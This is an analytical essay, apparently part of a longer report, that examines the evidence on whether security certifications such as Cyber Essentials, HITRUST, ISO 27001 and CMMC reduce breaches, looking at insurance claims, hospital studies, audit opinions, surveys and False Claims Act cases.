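NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60 per cent less likely to need to make an insurance claim. The following year's review gave a figure of 80 per cent, based on claims from 2022. In October 2024, the cyber security minister, Clark, announced a figure of 92 per cent in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and offered it as proof that the scheme works.

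| Year of publication | Reduction in claims | Relative risk of a claim | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | 0.40 | Not stated |
| 2023 | 80% | 0.20 | Uncertified holders of the same policy |
| 2024 | 92% | 0.08 | "Those without" the certificate |

Anne W attributes the latest figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, names AIG as the insurer and Sutcliffe & Co as the broker that administers the policy. None of the official statements gives the number of policies or claims in either group, the size of the firms, or the method. They also don't make clear whether the 92 per cent and 80 per cent figures come from the same kind of comparison.

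The description of the 2023 comparison is puzzling because uncertified firms shouldn't be able to hold the free policy. It comes only with a certificate, and a firm can't renew it without renewing the certificate. The uncertified group probably consists of firms that bought similar cover separately, in which case the two groups got their insurance in very different ways.

Without the counts, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 60 to 92 per cent is luck. Suppose 1,000 uncertified policyholders made 10 claims and 10,000 certified ones made 8. The claim rates would be 1 per cent and 0.08 per cent, so the certified rate would be 92 per cent lower. It would be 80 per cent lower if the certified firms had made 20 claims, and 60 per cent lower if they had made 40. If the certified firms had still made 8 claims but the uncertified firms had made 5 instead of 10, the difference would be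 84 per cent.

The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page and NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* page both attribute the 92 per cent figure to organizations with the controls "in place", but the published descriptions of the data compare firms with and without the certificate. Many firms have the controls without being certified. In a 2023 government survey that Pye Tait Consulting cites, 20 per cent of businesses reported following the controls in all five areas, far more than were certified.

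### Who holds the policies

The free policy is available only to organizations that have a turnover below £20 million and have certified the whole organization. The 92 per cent figure therefore describes, at best, smaller firms with a certificate of the widest possible scope. A bank can infer very little from it about a large supplier, or about one that certified a single department.

Firm size could bias the comparison in either direction. If the uncertified policyholders include firms above the £20 million limit, those firms probably claim more often because they have more staff and machines to attack, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. Below the limit, certified firms are probably larger than average, which would make it look less effective. Only 0.2 per cent of businesses with fewer than 10 staff hold the certificate, compared with 3.8 per cent of those with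 10 to 49 and 12.6 per cent of those with 50 to 249. The insurer could show the effect of firm size by publishing claim rates by turnover.

A bigger problem is that certified and uncertified firms get their insurance differently. Uncertified firms have to choose to pay for cyber insurance, and those that expect trouble are more likely to do so. Certified firms only have to opt in, at no extra cost, so the free policy will attract many low-risk firms that would never have bought one. Certified firms that feel especially exposed may already have better cover elsewhere, and IASME tells them they can opt out of the free policy. Both tendencies would widen the gap in claims even if the five controls had no effect.

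Certified firms may also be less likely to claim after the same incident. The free policy pays at most £25,000, and the firm bears the first £1,000 of a claim. A firm that opted in by ticking a box months ago may forget it is insured, whereas one that pays a premium will probably remember. But the policy includes a 24-hour helpline and specialist support, which gives a small firm without IT staff a good reason to call.

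The policy excludes money stolen electronically and cyber fraud. This exclusion favours the scheme, because firewalls and software updates do little to stop an employee from paying a fake invoice. If the uncertified firms' policies had the same exclusion, the claims data leave out these losses, and the reduction in all losses from cybercrime would be smaller than 92 per cent.

Insurance claims are a useful stand-in for breaches in some ways, because the insurer has a financial reason to check that each incident happened and the victim has a financial reason to report it. But a theft that nobody notices produces no claim. Claims also leave out uninsured firms, and only 37 per cent of businesses reported having cover against cyber risks in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2023*.

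### How much of the gap could be selection

Fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 5 million eligible organizations were certified in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, so the firms that seek certification are unusual and a selection effect could be large. Pye Tait Consulting asked current and past certificate holders how far they would have put the controls in place without becoming certified. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answers for the five controls ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If the firms are right, certification changed little and most of the difference in claims must have another cause.

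These users may be overrating themselves, as Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges. One large company told the evaluators that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their lives that nobody would have been monitoring without Cyber Essentials. 35 per cent of users first got certified mainly because of government contracts. A firm that certifies because a contract requires it isn't necessarily more careful than its competitors, so these firms should weaken the selection effect.

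Selection alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 92 per cent, because certification would have to separate careful firms from careless ones almost perfectly. Suppose every firm is either careful or careless, and 80 per cent of the uncertified policyholders are careless. Even if careful firms never had an incident, selection could explain the whole gap only if no more than 6.4 per cent of certified firms (8 per cent of 80) were careless.

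A mixture of causes is much more plausible. In the next example, the yearly risk of an incident that the policy covers is 1 per cent for careful firms and 6 per cent for careless ones. Careful firms make up 80 per cent of certified firms and 20 per cent of uncertified ones. The table adds one cause at a time.

| Causes at work | Claims per 10,000 certified firms | Claims per 10,000 uncertified firms | Gap |
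|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 200 | 500 | 60% |
| Certified firms also claim for only half of their incidents | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| The certification work also prevents 60% of incidents | 40 | 500 | 92% |

A 92 per cent gap in claims is therefore compatible with a protective effect of 60 per cent, although the numbers in this example are invented and others would give a different split. A 60 per cent effect would still be excellent for five basic controls, but a government that expected certification to prevent 92 per cent of incidents at new firms would be overestimating its effect.

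The insurer could narrow the range by comparing each firm's claims before and after certification, or by separately analysing firms that certified because a contract required it. In a similar case, one of the UK's largest wealth managers asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80 per cent. Because the request went to the whole network, certification was not simply a choice made by the more careful businesses. However, the summary gives no incident counts and no comparison with similar businesses over the same period, so other changes at the company could explain some of the fall.

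### The 2024 evaluation

The government published Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation on the day of the minister's speech. It is based mainly on two surveys from late 2023, one of 606 current or past certificate holders and the other of 516 organizations that had never been certified. The evaluators asked about opinions and practices. They did not compare the two groups' breach rates because they considered successful attacks too infrequent and firms too reluctant to disclose them.

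The minister quoted the finding that 82 per cent of certificate holders are confident that the controls protect them against common threats. This is weak evidence, because the organizations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security. Pye Tait Consulting suspects overconfidence. The samples are also imperfect, because certification bodies passed the first survey on to their own clients and only 6 per cent of the organizations telephoned for the second took part.

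The minister also told her audience that organizations that require the certificate from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The survey offers little support for this. Of 315 users who answered a question about incidents in their supply chain, 8 per cent (about 25) had noticed a reduction since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage that risk, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to tell. The requirement may still work, because most firms would not see a fall in events that are already rare.

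Among 53 organizations that held an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent reported that they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. With so few organizations, the true share could be between about 29 and 55 per cent, and some may have misjudged their own systems. But the result fits the design of ISO 27001, which lets firms choose their controls, so a certificate doesn't guarantee that a firm meets all five.

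### What the controls stop on paper

*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a study funded by the UK government, provides the best evidence that the controls themselves help. The researchers randomly selected 200 vulnerabilities from the public lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that were unsuitable. They included only flaws that a remote attacker could exploit with freely available tools and little expertise. For each one, they judged on paper whether the five controls would stop an attack.

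| Result with the five controls | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | 131 | 65.5% |
| Partly mitigated | 61 | 30.5% |
| Not mitigated | 8 | 4.0% |

In 59 of the 61 partial cases, the firm stays exposed until the manufacturer releases a fix. The 8 failures involved products with flaws that no update could repair.

Pye Tait Consulting seems to have misread the research when it says that the controls mitigated 99 per cent of the 200 vulnerabilities. The researchers' figure of "more than 99%" refers to the vulnerabilities that applied to four small firms whose networks they had modelled, and it includes those that were only partly mitigated, about a third of the total. For all 200 vulnerabilities, the figure is 96 per cent, including partial mitigation. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, found 137 vulnerabilities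 that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of these and partly mitigated another 29 per cent.

These shares don't measure reductions in breaches, because attackers don't pick vulnerabilities at random and a single remaining one may be all they need. The 2015 study left out insiders, targeted attacks and social engineering, in which the attacker deceives a member of staff. It also assumed that the controls were working, but a certified firm may have answered the questionnaire wrongly or later let a control lapse. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on the scheme, notes that several high-profile victims in the UK held the certificate when they were attacked. The two studies do establish that prompt updates and sensible settings block many common attacks, so it would be surprising if selection explained the whole gap in claims.

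### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST is an American certifier with many clients in healthcare. According to its *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 0.38 per cent of certified environments reported a breach in 2025, down from 0.59 per cent in 2024 and 0.64 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. HITRUST also reports that 0.56 per cent had a breach "over the prior four years", but this is the average of the four yearly rates. An environment that stayed certified throughout would have had a risk of about 2.2 per cent over the four years.

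HITRUST collects this information more systematically than most certifiers. Its contracts require clients to report breaches of certified environments, and its assessors ask about breaches a year after the most extensive type of assessment, but clients can't report breaches they haven't detected. HITRUST staff also search public sources for unreported cases.

For comparison, HITRUST cites four surveys in which 40 per cent or more of companies had suffered a breach. These surveys measure something different from HITRUST's own figure, so the implication that certified environments are more than 100 times safer than other companies can't be taken literally. The British survey counts businesses that experienced a "breach or attack", which can include attacks that failed. Another covers only companies with revenue above $1 billion, and a third, as HITRUST summarizes it, set no time limit on when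 the breach occurred.

The surveys also count breaches anywhere in a company, while HITRUST counts only those inside the certified environment. Suppose a company has a 4 per cent yearly risk of a breach, and the certified environment accounts for a tenth of that risk. The environment's risk would be 0.4 per cent, close to HITRUST's figure, even if certification had no effect. A year earlier, HITRUST (2025) described its rate as applying to certified "organizations", which hides this difference.

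HITRUST adds that none of the 50 largest healthcare breaches reported to the US health department in 2025 occurred in a certified environment. Like PECB's claim about ISO 27001, this means little unless we know what share of comparable systems is certified, which HITRUST doesn't give. If certification had no effect, the chance of finding no certified environments among the 50 would be about 61 per cent if 1 per cent of comparable systems were certified, and about 8 per cent if 5 per cent were.

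HITRUST has no comparison group of similar environments that lack the certificate and are monitored just as closely. It may not be able to assemble one, but it scores every environment it certifies, so it could check whether those that barely passed have more breaches than those with high scores. At an annual breach rate of 0.38 per cent, 1,000 environments produce fewer than four breaches a year, so HITRUST would need to combine several years of data.

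## Statistical studies of certification and security controls

The insurance figures don't show how much of the gap in claims is a selection effect. Studies that match similar organizations or follow the same ones over time can estimate this better, but few use breaches as the outcome, and much of that work concerns American hospitals.

### Hospitals that attested to "meaningful use"

From 2011, American hospitals could earn federal payments by attesting that they made "meaningful use" of electronic health records. That year's rules had a single measure on privacy and security, which required hospitals to conduct or review a security risk analysis and make updates as necessary, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2010). Hospitals attested to this themselves, so attestation is closer to a self-assessment than to an ISO 27001 certificate.

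Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, examined how attestation affected data breaches. They matched attesting hospitals with others that appeared about equally likely to attest, based on observable characteristics, then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if outsiders breached 15 in 1,000 attesting hospitals the year before attestation and 9 the year after, while the figures for the matched hospitals were 14 and 12, the estimated effect would be four fewer breaches per 1,000 hospitals. Breaches at attesting hospitals would have fallen by six, but two of those would presumably have disappeared anyway.

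This method removes differences that were there all along, such as careful management, but it can't remove those that arise at the same time as the attestation. For example, a hospital might hire a new head of security who both improves its defences and completes the attestation paperwork, and the improvement would then look like an effect of attesting.

| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
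|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Internal, accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal, malicious | No link | No link |

The result for external breaches makes sense if the risk analysis revealed weaknesses that the hospital fixed once. "No further improvement" may also mean that the gain lasted but didn't grow, which would still be valuable.

The early rise in accidental breaches is harder to interpret. A hospital that reviews its risks may simply detect more of its accidents, such as lost laptops and misdirected files. Electronic records may also have contributed to the rise. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches* (2019) found that hospitals had about three times the risk of a breach after they introduced electronic records. Attestation was meant to encourage hospitals to adopt such records, so comparisons of attesting hospitals with others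 may mix the effects of the security work and the new record system. If the record system also made external breaches more likely, Kwon and Johnson's estimate understates the benefit of the security work.

Chance could also easily explain one or two of Kwon and Johnson's six results, because they split breaches into three types and two periods, leaving few in each group. In a separate sample of hospitals, described in *Beyond the click*, only 3 per cent reported a breach in a given year. At that rate, a thousand hospitals would have about 30 breaches a year.

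Many hospitals may also have attested to risk analyses that were inadequate. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites federal audits from 2016 and 2017, in which 86 per cent of the organizations under the health privacy law had failed to do an in-depth risk analysis. These organizations aren't all hospitals, and some may never have attested. But if attesting hospitals were similar, most of them had declared something that an auditor would not have accepted, and the study measured the effect of claiming to have done a risk analysis more than the effect of doing one.

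Joining a network with its own security rules may do more to prevent breaches than attesting to security. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* summarizes a study by Wattal and colleagues of more than 3,000 American hospitals between 2010 and 2015. Hospitals that joined a health information exchange, through which they share patient records, became 35 per cent less likely to have a breach. They also adopted more security software, and the reduction was larger in states with security laws for these exchanges. Membership isn't a certificate. Unlike most readers of a certificate, other members have a reason to care whether a hospital's security is real, because an intruder there may be able to reach data they share.

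### Smaller and less mature organizations gain more

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison for ISO 27001 comes from Norway's electricity grid. Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, analysed how certification affects the technical security of grid operators. According to his university page, he found a significant positive effect for small operators, an inconclusive effect for medium-sized operators and a sign of a negative effect for large operators.

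The outcome here is technical security, not breaches. Norway can't have many large grid operators, so the negative result may depend on a handful of companies. If the result is real, large operators may be putting effort into documents for the auditor that they would otherwise have put into their systems. Or the large operators that sought a certificate may have been those whose customers or regulators were already worried about them. ISO 27001 is mainly a managerial standard, and Toftegaard's doctoral thesis concludes that regulators should require both managerial and technical measures and vary the requirements with company size.

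*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) found a similar split among 243 American hospitals, with breaches as an outcome. Compliance significantly improved actual security at hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect at those with mature ones. Kwon and Johnson measured perceived compliance, which could differ from what an assessor would find. They also had to estimate two effects at once, since compliance may prevent breaches and a breach may change how compliant a hospital considers itself. Separating these effects relies on assumptions about which factors affect only perceived compliance or only breaches.

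*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a paper on breach disclosure laws, cites research in which investment in IT security reduced breaches at less digitalized organizations but increased them at highly digitalized ones.

The likely reason is that an organization with few controls gains a lot from a standard that requires the obvious ones, whereas a bank with a hundred security staff already has them. If so, an average relative risk for all certified firms would understate the benefit for a small supplier and overstate it for a large one. Each of the three studies measures a different characteristic (size, maturity or digitalization), so none establishes this alone, but their results point in the same direction despite using different data.

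### Auditors' opinions and breaches at listed companies

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has produced a large body of data for testing whether auditors' opinions predict breaches. The Act requires listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Management reports on these controls under section 302, and outside auditors also give an opinion on them under section 404. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compared these reports for 3,398 companies with 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 of them.

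In Westland's model, an adverse opinion under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is associated with about 8.5 per cent more breaches, and effective controls under section 302 with about 2.9 per cent fewer. Westland describes the outside audits as three times as informative as management's own reports, which supports the view that an outside assessment is worth more than a self-assessment. But both effects are small. If the 8.5 per cent is a relative change, it would correspond to a yearly risk of about 3.3 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

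The results differ greatly by type of breach. Auditors had given an adverse opinion in every case of payment card fraud and in about a third of insider breaches. The card result rests on at most 12 cases, the total in Westland's collection of 388 breaches, which includes breaches at unlisted organizations. The opinions were poor at identifying weaknesses that led to hacking, the threat most buyers of a security certificate have in mind. That isn't surprising, since these auditors examine controls that protect the accuracy of the accounts.

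Westland also counts lost laptops and other portable devices as a failure, because the auditors had judged controls effective in 88 per cent of those cases. This overlooks the base rate. Adverse opinions were rare among all companies, falling from about 10 per cent of audits in 2005 to about 2 per cent by 2009. If the other 12 per cent of the companies that lost devices had adverse opinions, and the general rate was 5 per cent, then

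relative risk with an adverse opinion = (0.12 / 0.05) ÷ (0.88 / 0.95) ≈ 2.6

Companies with an adverse opinion would have lost devices more than twice as often as other companies. At a general rate of 10 per cent, they would have lost them only about 1.2 times as often. So the audits may have been informative about portable devices too, though this is hard to reconcile with the small effects in Westland's model.

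Westland also cites an industry estimate that only 3 to 30 per cent of breaches become public. Companies with strong controls may detect more of their breaches, which could again hide part of the difference.

### Why firms with more controls report more attacks

When researchers count security controls instead of certificates, they usually find in the raw data that better-protected organizations report more incidents.

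Attackers' choice of targets is part of the reason. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compares 205 yearly records from breached hospitals with 2,405 from hospitals that never had a breach. The breached hospitals had about three times as much IT capital ($32 million against $11 million) and spent almost four times as much on IT staff. They were also much larger, and 61 per cent were teaching hospitals, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Large teaching hospitals have more data worth stealing as well as more IT staff, so the comparison does not show that IT staff cause breaches.

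Firms also buy protection after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 American organizations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not been attacked. It used a commercial database to identify which security products each organization used before and after the attacks.

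| Average per organization | Attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security products | 2.4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Product categories covered (of 12) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

In 2018, the organizations that were later attacked had no more protection than the others. The 2022 figures alone would show only that organizations with more security products were more likely to have been attacked.

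Among organizations of similar size and industry, the number of security products an organization had in 2018 didn't predict whether it would be attacked. This casts doubt on judging a firm by a list of its controls. However, the sample is small, and the database may miss some products. It also can't show whether anyone configured a product properly or acted on its warnings. Target's staff, for example, apparently failed to act on the warnings they received.

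### The Israeli survey

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to overcome these problems. It uses a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses with more than 10 employees, to which 2,020 of 2,500 firms responded in 2020 and 2021. The survey asked firms which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

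Six of the measures were basic: a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. They overlap considerably with the five Cyber Essentials controls, which, Such and colleagues found, would stop many common attacks.

Of the 993 firms analysed, 46 per cent had handled an attack and 37 per cent used all six basic measures. In an ordinary regression controlling for size, industry and use of technology, firms with all six were about 10 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack.

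To get around this problem, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many controls a firm has but is otherwise unconnected with whether it suffers an incident. An ideal one would be a lottery in which the government randomly paid some firms to install the six measures. A researcher could then compare incidents at firms that were paid and firms that were not, and neither past attacks nor a firm's attractiveness to attackers could explain the difference.

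Firms were not assigned controls at random, so Gandal and colleagues used firms' answers to another question. The Israeli National Cyber Directorate had issued more than 140 pages of guidance on cyber defence in June 2017. The 993 firms were those that said they knew of this guidance, and 384 of them claimed to have implemented it fully. The researchers take a claim of full implementation as a sign that a firm was vigilant, and so had probably installed its controls before the 12 months in question.

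The calculation has three steps:

1. With other characteristics held constant, firms that claimed full implementation were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six basic measures.
2. They were about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack, as the published estimates imply.
3. If the measures explain the whole of that difference, having all six reduces the chance of an attack by 5.8 / 0.154, or about 38 points.

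Gandal and colleagues report that the six measures reduce the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent for large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services and sell online.

This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. Its p-value of 0.09 is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. The researchers also didn't estimate the effect separately for large firms. Their model applies the same 38-point reduction to every firm, so the predicted chance for small firms without any of the listed risk factors falls from 26 per cent to minus 12, which is impossible. The effect must therefore vary between firms, and the figures for large firms may be wrong because they rely on the average effect.

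A second version of the analysis uses the number of measures each firm has, out of all 20. Moving from 13 to 18 reduces the same large firms' chance of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent. Firms with all six basic measures have 18 measures on average and the others have 13, so both versions describe roughly the same improvement. The estimated effect is 38 percentage points in the first version and 23 in the second. The first estimate probably includes some of the effect of the other measures.

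### Is the instrument valid?

The claim of full implementation predicts how many controls a firm has, and the link is statistically strong. It is doubtful whether the claim affects incidents only through those controls.

A vigilant firm probably differs from others in ways the survey didn't record. It may train its staff better, act on warnings faster and choose its suppliers more carefully. It may also use the listed measures more thoroughly, which the survey's yes-or-no answers couldn't show. A company that requires two-factor authentication for every account gives the same answer as one that requires it for a few administrators. The calculation attributes all these advantages to the listed measures, and dividing by 0.154 magnifies their effect more than sixfold. If vigilance reduced attacks by 3 points in other ways, the effect of the six measures would fall from 38 points to 18.

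The survey contains a hint of this:

| Share of firms that handled an attack | Claimed full implementation | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic measures | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

Among firms with all six measures, those that claimed full implementation had far fewer incidents. Gandal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because the other firms may have installed their measures only after an attack. That explanation is plausible, but the figures are equally consistent with vigilance helping in ways that a list of controls doesn't capture.

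The instrument is also a self-assessment, which firms completed while reporting their incidents. A manager who has just spent weeks dealing with an attack may be less inclined to say that the firm had fully implemented the guidance. This would resemble Visa's decision to judge Heartland noncompliant after its breach. Before any adjustment, 42 per cent of the firms that claimed full implementation had handled an attack, compared with 49 per cent of the others. If about 30 attacked firms had answered "partial" only because of the attack, counting them as full implementers would eliminate the difference.

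Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument is imperfect but argue that their estimate is conservative. Some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would make implementation look less effective than it is. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the two described above, and nobody knows which is larger. The researchers also point out that the two groups of firms look similar on paper. That helps, but a difference in vigilance wouldn't show up in revenue or industry.

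The survey's simplest figures may be the most useful to a customer. Firms that claimed full implementation had a relative risk of 0.42 / 0.49, or about 0.86, so the claim predicted slightly fewer incidents. A list of the firm's controls, taken at face value, would have predicted more incidents. The controls may well reduce risk substantially, as the researchers conclude, but knowing which controls a firm has may not help a customer much in identifying safe firms.

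### What the survey counted as an incident

The survey's question covers both successful breaches and attempts that a firm's security team had to deal with. Only about 10 per cent of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm from it, or roughly 46 of the 993. The fall from 80 to 42 per cent therefore doesn't measure breaches. Hajizada and colleagues, including three of the Israeli study's researchers, still cite it as evidence that security products make a data breach less likely.

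Counting attempts could distort the result in either direction. Malware detection, one of the six measures, may lead firms to report more incidents for the same number of attacks. On the other hand, well-maintained systems block many attacks automatically, which reduces the security team's workload, but those attacks may not be the ones that would have led to a serious theft.

The researchers couldn't use harm as the outcome because firms find it hard to estimate and few reported any. A follow-up survey could ask whether an outsider had gained access to data or systems, and when the firm had installed each control. Knowing the installation dates would remove much of the need for an instrumental variable.

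### Predicting breaches from outside

Some of the best predictions of breaches require no cooperation from the firm. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, to predict which organizations would later report a breach. They used publicly visible signs of badly configured networks and records of spam, phishing and other malicious activity coming from each organization's network. Gandal and colleagues report that these crude measures did predict later breaches, and they describe two related studies. Sarabi and colleagues (2016) added information about each organization's business to estimate the risk of different kinds of incident by industry. Nagle and colleagues (2017) found that networks with more open ports, the points at which a computer accepts connections, had more activity from botnets,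 which are groups of hijacked machines.

An open port can be a useful sign even if a later attacker doesn't get in through it, because a firm that neglects the publicly visible parts of its network probably neglects the rest too. The scan therefore partly measures how careful a firm is, and it isn't limited to a scope the firm chose.

Such predictions can be useful even if most warnings are false. Suppose 3 per cent of organizations have a breach each year, and a scan flags 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 organizations, the scan flags 212, of which 18 have a breach (8.5 per cent). Of the 788 it doesn't flag, 12 have a breach (1.5 per cent). More than nine in ten flagged organizations have no breach, but the relative risk for organizations with a clean scan, compared with flagged ones, is about 0.18. This is much lower than the 0.5 for the certificate in the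 first section's invented example.

Companies such as BitSight now sell ratings based on this approach. In *Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations*, Doś, Flori and colleagues analysed BitSight's 2022 ratings of 1,211 firms in the United States, Europe and China. Financial and healthcare firms tended to have better ratings, while larger and more profitable firms had worse ones. These findings concern ratings rather than breaches. BitSight's ratings take past incidents into account, so any test of whether they predict a breach has to use ratings from before it happened. Otherwise, the breach itself may have caused the bad rating.

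Outside scans would not have revealed the signing key that a former Coupang developer took with him, or the contractor's password that opened PowerSchool's support portal. Scans may also become less informative as more customers rely on them. A firm that would lose contracts over a bad rating can close the visible ports without improving anything else, which is easy for careful and careless firms alike.

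Researchers could use external security scans to help evaluate certificates. They could scan certified and uncertified firms, group those with similar scores, and compare their later breaches. If certified firms had fewer breaches within each group, the certificate would help predict breaches beyond what the scan shows. The scores would also be a better proxy for a firm's carefulness than its size or industry.

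### Stock prices

Studies disagree about how share prices react when companies obtain ISO 27001 certification. Deane and colleagues found a gain of 0.72 per cent over two days for 111 announcements in the United States, according to *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019). That paper's own analysis found significant losses for 76 ISO 27001 certifications in many countries, but gains for 145 Cyber Essentials certificates held by large British companies. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen) describes two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no significant benefit.

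These studies wouldn't be evidence about breaches even if they agreed. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and certification can affect earnings by winning contracts or adding costs. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors may take a new certificate as a hint that the company has had a breach it didn't disclose. Investors who think certification makes a company safer have no better data than anyone else. In *ISO/IEC 27001*, Podrecca (2023) studied profits at 143 listed American companies. Profits aren't evidence about breaches either, because a certificate that brings in customers can raise them whether or not it keeps intruders out.

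## Re-checks of CMMC and SOC 2 compliance claims

Most studies of certificates and breaches don't check whether certified firms have the controls their certificates describe. If the firms lack those controls, the studies compare two groups that differ mainly in their paperwork. A re-check, meaning a second, independent test of a compliance claim, can show that the claim is false, as re-checks did with the pollution audits in Gujarat. The evidence on security claims is less systematic and comes mostly from lawsuits against American contractors and a leak of SOC 2 reports.

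A compliance claim can mislead customers in three ways. The firm may claim controls it doesn't have. The auditor may confirm the claim without testing it properly. Or the firm and the auditor may both be honest, but the controls they describe have little to do with how attackers get in.

### Why the Pentagon wanted outside assessors

The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 private companies for goods and services, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. These companies often keep sensitive government information on their own computers. When they do, their contracts generally require them to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. For years, the department mainly took the contractors' word that they complied.

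Contractors report their compliance as a score. A firm starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203. The firm enters its score in a Defense Department database. The department's own assessors, at the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), examine only selected firms.

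The Defense Department introduced CMMC in 2020 to verify that contractors had the controls their contracts required. A 2021 revision cut the number of levels from five to three and let more firms assess themselves, but industry groups still objected to the cost, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The rollout began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow a year later, government assessments at Level 3 in 2027, and the full programme in 2028. About 80,000 contractors would need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*.

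### Scores in the False Claims Act cases

The best public evidence that self-reported scores can be badly wrong comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which penalizes firms that knowingly submit false payment claims to the government. Private people, often employees, can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the old figure in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It agreed to pay $4.6 million and admitted these facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

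In November 2026, the defence and aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle False Claims Act allegations. *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), a law firm's article published by Legal 500, describes the allegations. Consultants allegedly told the companies in 2018 and 2024 that they lacked dozens of required controls. ILC Astrospace allegedly submitted no current score, and ILC Dover allegedly submitted an assessment that broke the rules on dates, documentation and method. The companies did not admit liability.

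| Score | Points | Points lost, out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP's own report, January 2021 | 104 | 6 |
| Minimum for a conditional CMMC Level 2 certificate | 88 | 22 |
| ILC, from the consultants' findings of September 2024 (alleged) | 21 | 89 |
| ILC, from the consultants' findings of November 2018 (alleged) | −59 | 169 |
| MORSECORP, according to its consultant, July 2022 | −142 | 252 |

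Since a company loses at most five points for each requirement it fails, MORSECORP must have failed at least 51 of the 110. Any controls that lapsed in the eighteen months between its own score and the consultant's can't explain much of the 246-point gap, and MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time between January 2018 and February 2023. It also admitted that for the first three of those years it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, which is the document an assessor would normally ask for first.

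In both cases, outside consultants apparently gave the firm an accurate and unwelcome answer. This is a little surprising, given the evidence that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them. The consultants were probably candid because they were giving private advice. A flattering report helps a firm that needs a certificate to win a contract, but not one that wants to know its weaknesses. So these cases show that outsiders can find the missing controls, but not that they would have reported them if a certificate had depended on the result.

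The Justice Department has also pursued claims about products. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it sold systems with known vulnerabilities and falsely certified to federal agencies that it complied with ISO and NIST standards, according to Mondaq's *Hardening Software Security*. Swiss Automation, a small machining company in Illinois, paid $421,234 over inadequate protection for drawings of parts it made for defence contractors, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

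These cases provide no evidence about breach rates, so a customer can't use them to learn whether a score of −142 predicts more breaches than a score of 104. The Justice Department's announcement about MORSECORP mentions no breach, and the allegations against ILC don't identify one. In the Illumina case, the government argued that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. That argument makes legal sense because the government had paid for security it didn't receive.

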